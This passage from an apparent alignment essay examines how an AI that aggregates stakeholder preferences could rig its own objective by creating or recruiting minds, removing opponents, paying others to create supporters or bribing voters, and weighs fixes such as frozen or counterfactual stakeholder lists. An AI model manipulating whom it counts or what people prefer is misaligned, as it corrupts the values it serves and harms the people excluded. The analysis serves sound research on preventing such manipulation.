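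Looking further ahead can make influence more attractive. If creating the 21 minds lowered the score by 2 points once but then added 0.4 points each year, the system would recover the loss after five years. A system that planned only one year ahead would not create them, but it would also be worse at any task with delayed benefits.

### Protecting the list

Designers could freeze the list of stakeholders when the system starts, use the list that would have existed if the system had not acted, exclude anyone whose existence the system caused, or let existing stakeholders vote on additions. In the table, we assume that a frozen list records people's preferences as well as their names.

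| Change to the list | Frozen | As if the system had not acted | Excluding anyone it caused | Majority approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System creates minds | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked unless approved |
| System recruits existing people | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked unless approved |
| System removes people | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Others add minds before the start | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
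| Others add minds later, unprompted | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked unless approved |

None of the four stops others from adding minds before the start. An earlier date would help, but as Wei Dai objected, any past date favours the groups that were large at the time.

#### A frozen list

Freezing the list of who is counted makes learning uninfluenceable, because the system can only discover what the list already contains. But it leaves out every person born and every digital mind created after the freeze, however real their interests. They would have to rely on the goodwill of those on the list.

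Recording preferences along with names causes a further problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when his preferences were recorded, the system would push him back toward those beliefs whenever he changed his mind. If the designers record only names and ask for preferences later, the system can influence the answers.

Designers could update the list of who is counted every ten years, but a system that plans further ahead than that would have a reason to shape the next list. Letting designers add a group they forgot would also give the system something to manipulate. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs.

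An uninfluenceable list can still grow under a rule fixed in advance, as long as nothing the system does affects who joins. Such a rule is hard to find for a system powerful enough to affect births, migration and the economy.

#### The list without the system's actions

Armstrong and colleagues have a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling the system to follow the objective that people would have written in an envelope in an hour's time "if we had not turned you on". The system could still write its own message, but that would not change what people would otherwise have written. In symbols, the designers fix a default policy $\pi_0$, such as doing nothing, and define

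$$P(R\mid\eta,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default, but not on what the system actually does. In the 60/40 example, the default leads to A, so adding 21 supporters of B achieves nothing.

A list of the people who would have existed without the system can include later generations, unlike a frozen list. But if the system cured a disease, the people it saved would drop off the list, because they would have died without it. Once the system affected when couples meet and have children, hardly anyone born afterwards would be on the list either, because a child conceived a month later is a different child. Designers could instead use the predicted shares of opinion among the people who would have existed without the system, but this would replace the views of real people with a forecast about hypothetical ones.

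A historical case from Baum suggests that such forecasts are hard to make. He writes that Indigenous peoples might be a large majority in the Americas today if not for genocide, and that an AI following aggregate values might then care more about nonhumans and future generations. But imported diseases could have killed many people even if the Europeans had meant no harm, so nobody can calculate the missing population exactly. The case also raises the question of whose interference to undo. If we undo only the system's actions, the list still reflects every earlier killing and includes any copies that Dr. Evil made before the system started. If the developers would otherwise have run a different AI, the list also includes any minds that AI would have added.

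#### Excluding anyone the system caused to exist

This rule leaves out real digital minds because of who made them, which is not their fault. The rule also depends on what counts as causing someone to exist. On a broad reading, the system causes most later births, because it affects when people have children. On a narrow reading, the system causes only the minds it creates directly, so it could get around the rule by paying a company to create the 21 supporters of B.

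The narrow reading also gives the system a way to remove opponents. Suppose A's supporters are about to have thirty children through a fertility clinic. If the system takes over the clinic and carries out the procedures itself, the children lose their standing, even though they would have been born anyway.

#### Approval by existing stakeholders

If adding people requires a majority vote, A's sixty supporters can reject the 21, but they can also admit any number of people who agree with them and reject everyone else, which would keep A in power permanently. Digital minds whose interests conflict with the majority's might never get a vote, and the children of B's supporters might not either if the rule covered births. The system could still get its 21 approved by persuading or paying eleven of A's supporters to vote with B's forty.

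Requiring unanimous approval would protect both sides. It resembles an objective proposed by Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. In some of their examples, doing nothing is the only option that meets this condition. They suggest that this may be a reason to reconsider whether to build the system. With a stakeholder list, A's supporters would veto new supporters of B, and B's would veto new supporters of A, so the list would effectively be frozen.

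Designers could also forbid the system from having any effect on who is counted. Carroll and colleagues test a similar ban on influencing a person's preferences, and in most of their examples the ban leaves the system unable to do anything useful. A powerful system could likewise do almost nothing if it had to avoid affecting any birth or death.

### Using something other than aggregated preferences

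These difficulties might be a reason not to base an AI system's aim on aggregated preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to each system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the system be aligned with those standards. They treat preferences as evidence about people's values, not as the target. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up these answers would favour such a model, but a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto.

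This would make it useless to add some stakeholders. If the standard for a medical assistant is accuracy, adding 21 people who want a false answer doesn't make that answer acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect many AI systems with different standards instead of one system for all of humanity, so someone who gained control of one stakeholder list would gain less. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own.

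But someone still has to negotiate the standards, and numbers can matter there too. In a standard model of bargaining, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose the hundred people are dividing a budget, with a share x for A and the rest for B, and each person gains in proportion to their side's share. They would maximise

$$x^{60}(1-x)^{40}$$

which gives A 60% of the budget. After 21 more supporters of B join, the exponent 40 becomes 61, and A's share falls to 60/121, or just under half.

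The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different standard of agreement, in which nobody could reasonably reject the principles chosen. Under this standard, a thousand copies of a mind may have no stronger objection than one. But one new mind with a severe enough complaint could change the result, as it could under the rule that protects whoever does worst. An example is a mind built to suffer terribly unless the system promotes a certain product.

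*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would ideally reach, using methods that take few resources. Its possible definitions of that ideal include principles nobody could reasonably reject and simple aggregate benefit. If the ideal is aggregate benefit, the number of stakeholders matters again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow hypothetical agreements when real negotiation is impractical, but designers must then decide who takes part in the imagined negotiation. They end by calling for institutions that "make sure that a 'we' exists" to endorse the standards, but do not say how that group should admit new members.

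Aggregation can also happen again during training. If developers use many people's labels to teach a model what "harmless" means, the loss function again acts as an aggregation rule, as An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). The label pool is then another stakeholder list.

Baum closes by suggesting an ethical theory that does not depend on people's values, such as maximising total happiness, or combining such a theory with people's values. In the combined version, the system mainly maximises happiness and follows people's collective choices wherever that doesn't significantly reduce it. This would limit the harm that manufactured voters could do, but it would reward the system for creating happy minds. Baum acknowledges that someone could manipulate a happiness-based system by changing how much sentient beings can experience.

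Baum (2020) argued that designers who reject social choice still have to decide whether to count future generations or the AI itself, and that such decisions can matter more than whether they use social choice or another theory. If designers wrote all the standards themselves without consulting anyone, nobody could change the result by adding stakeholders, but everyone else would have to live with the designers' values.
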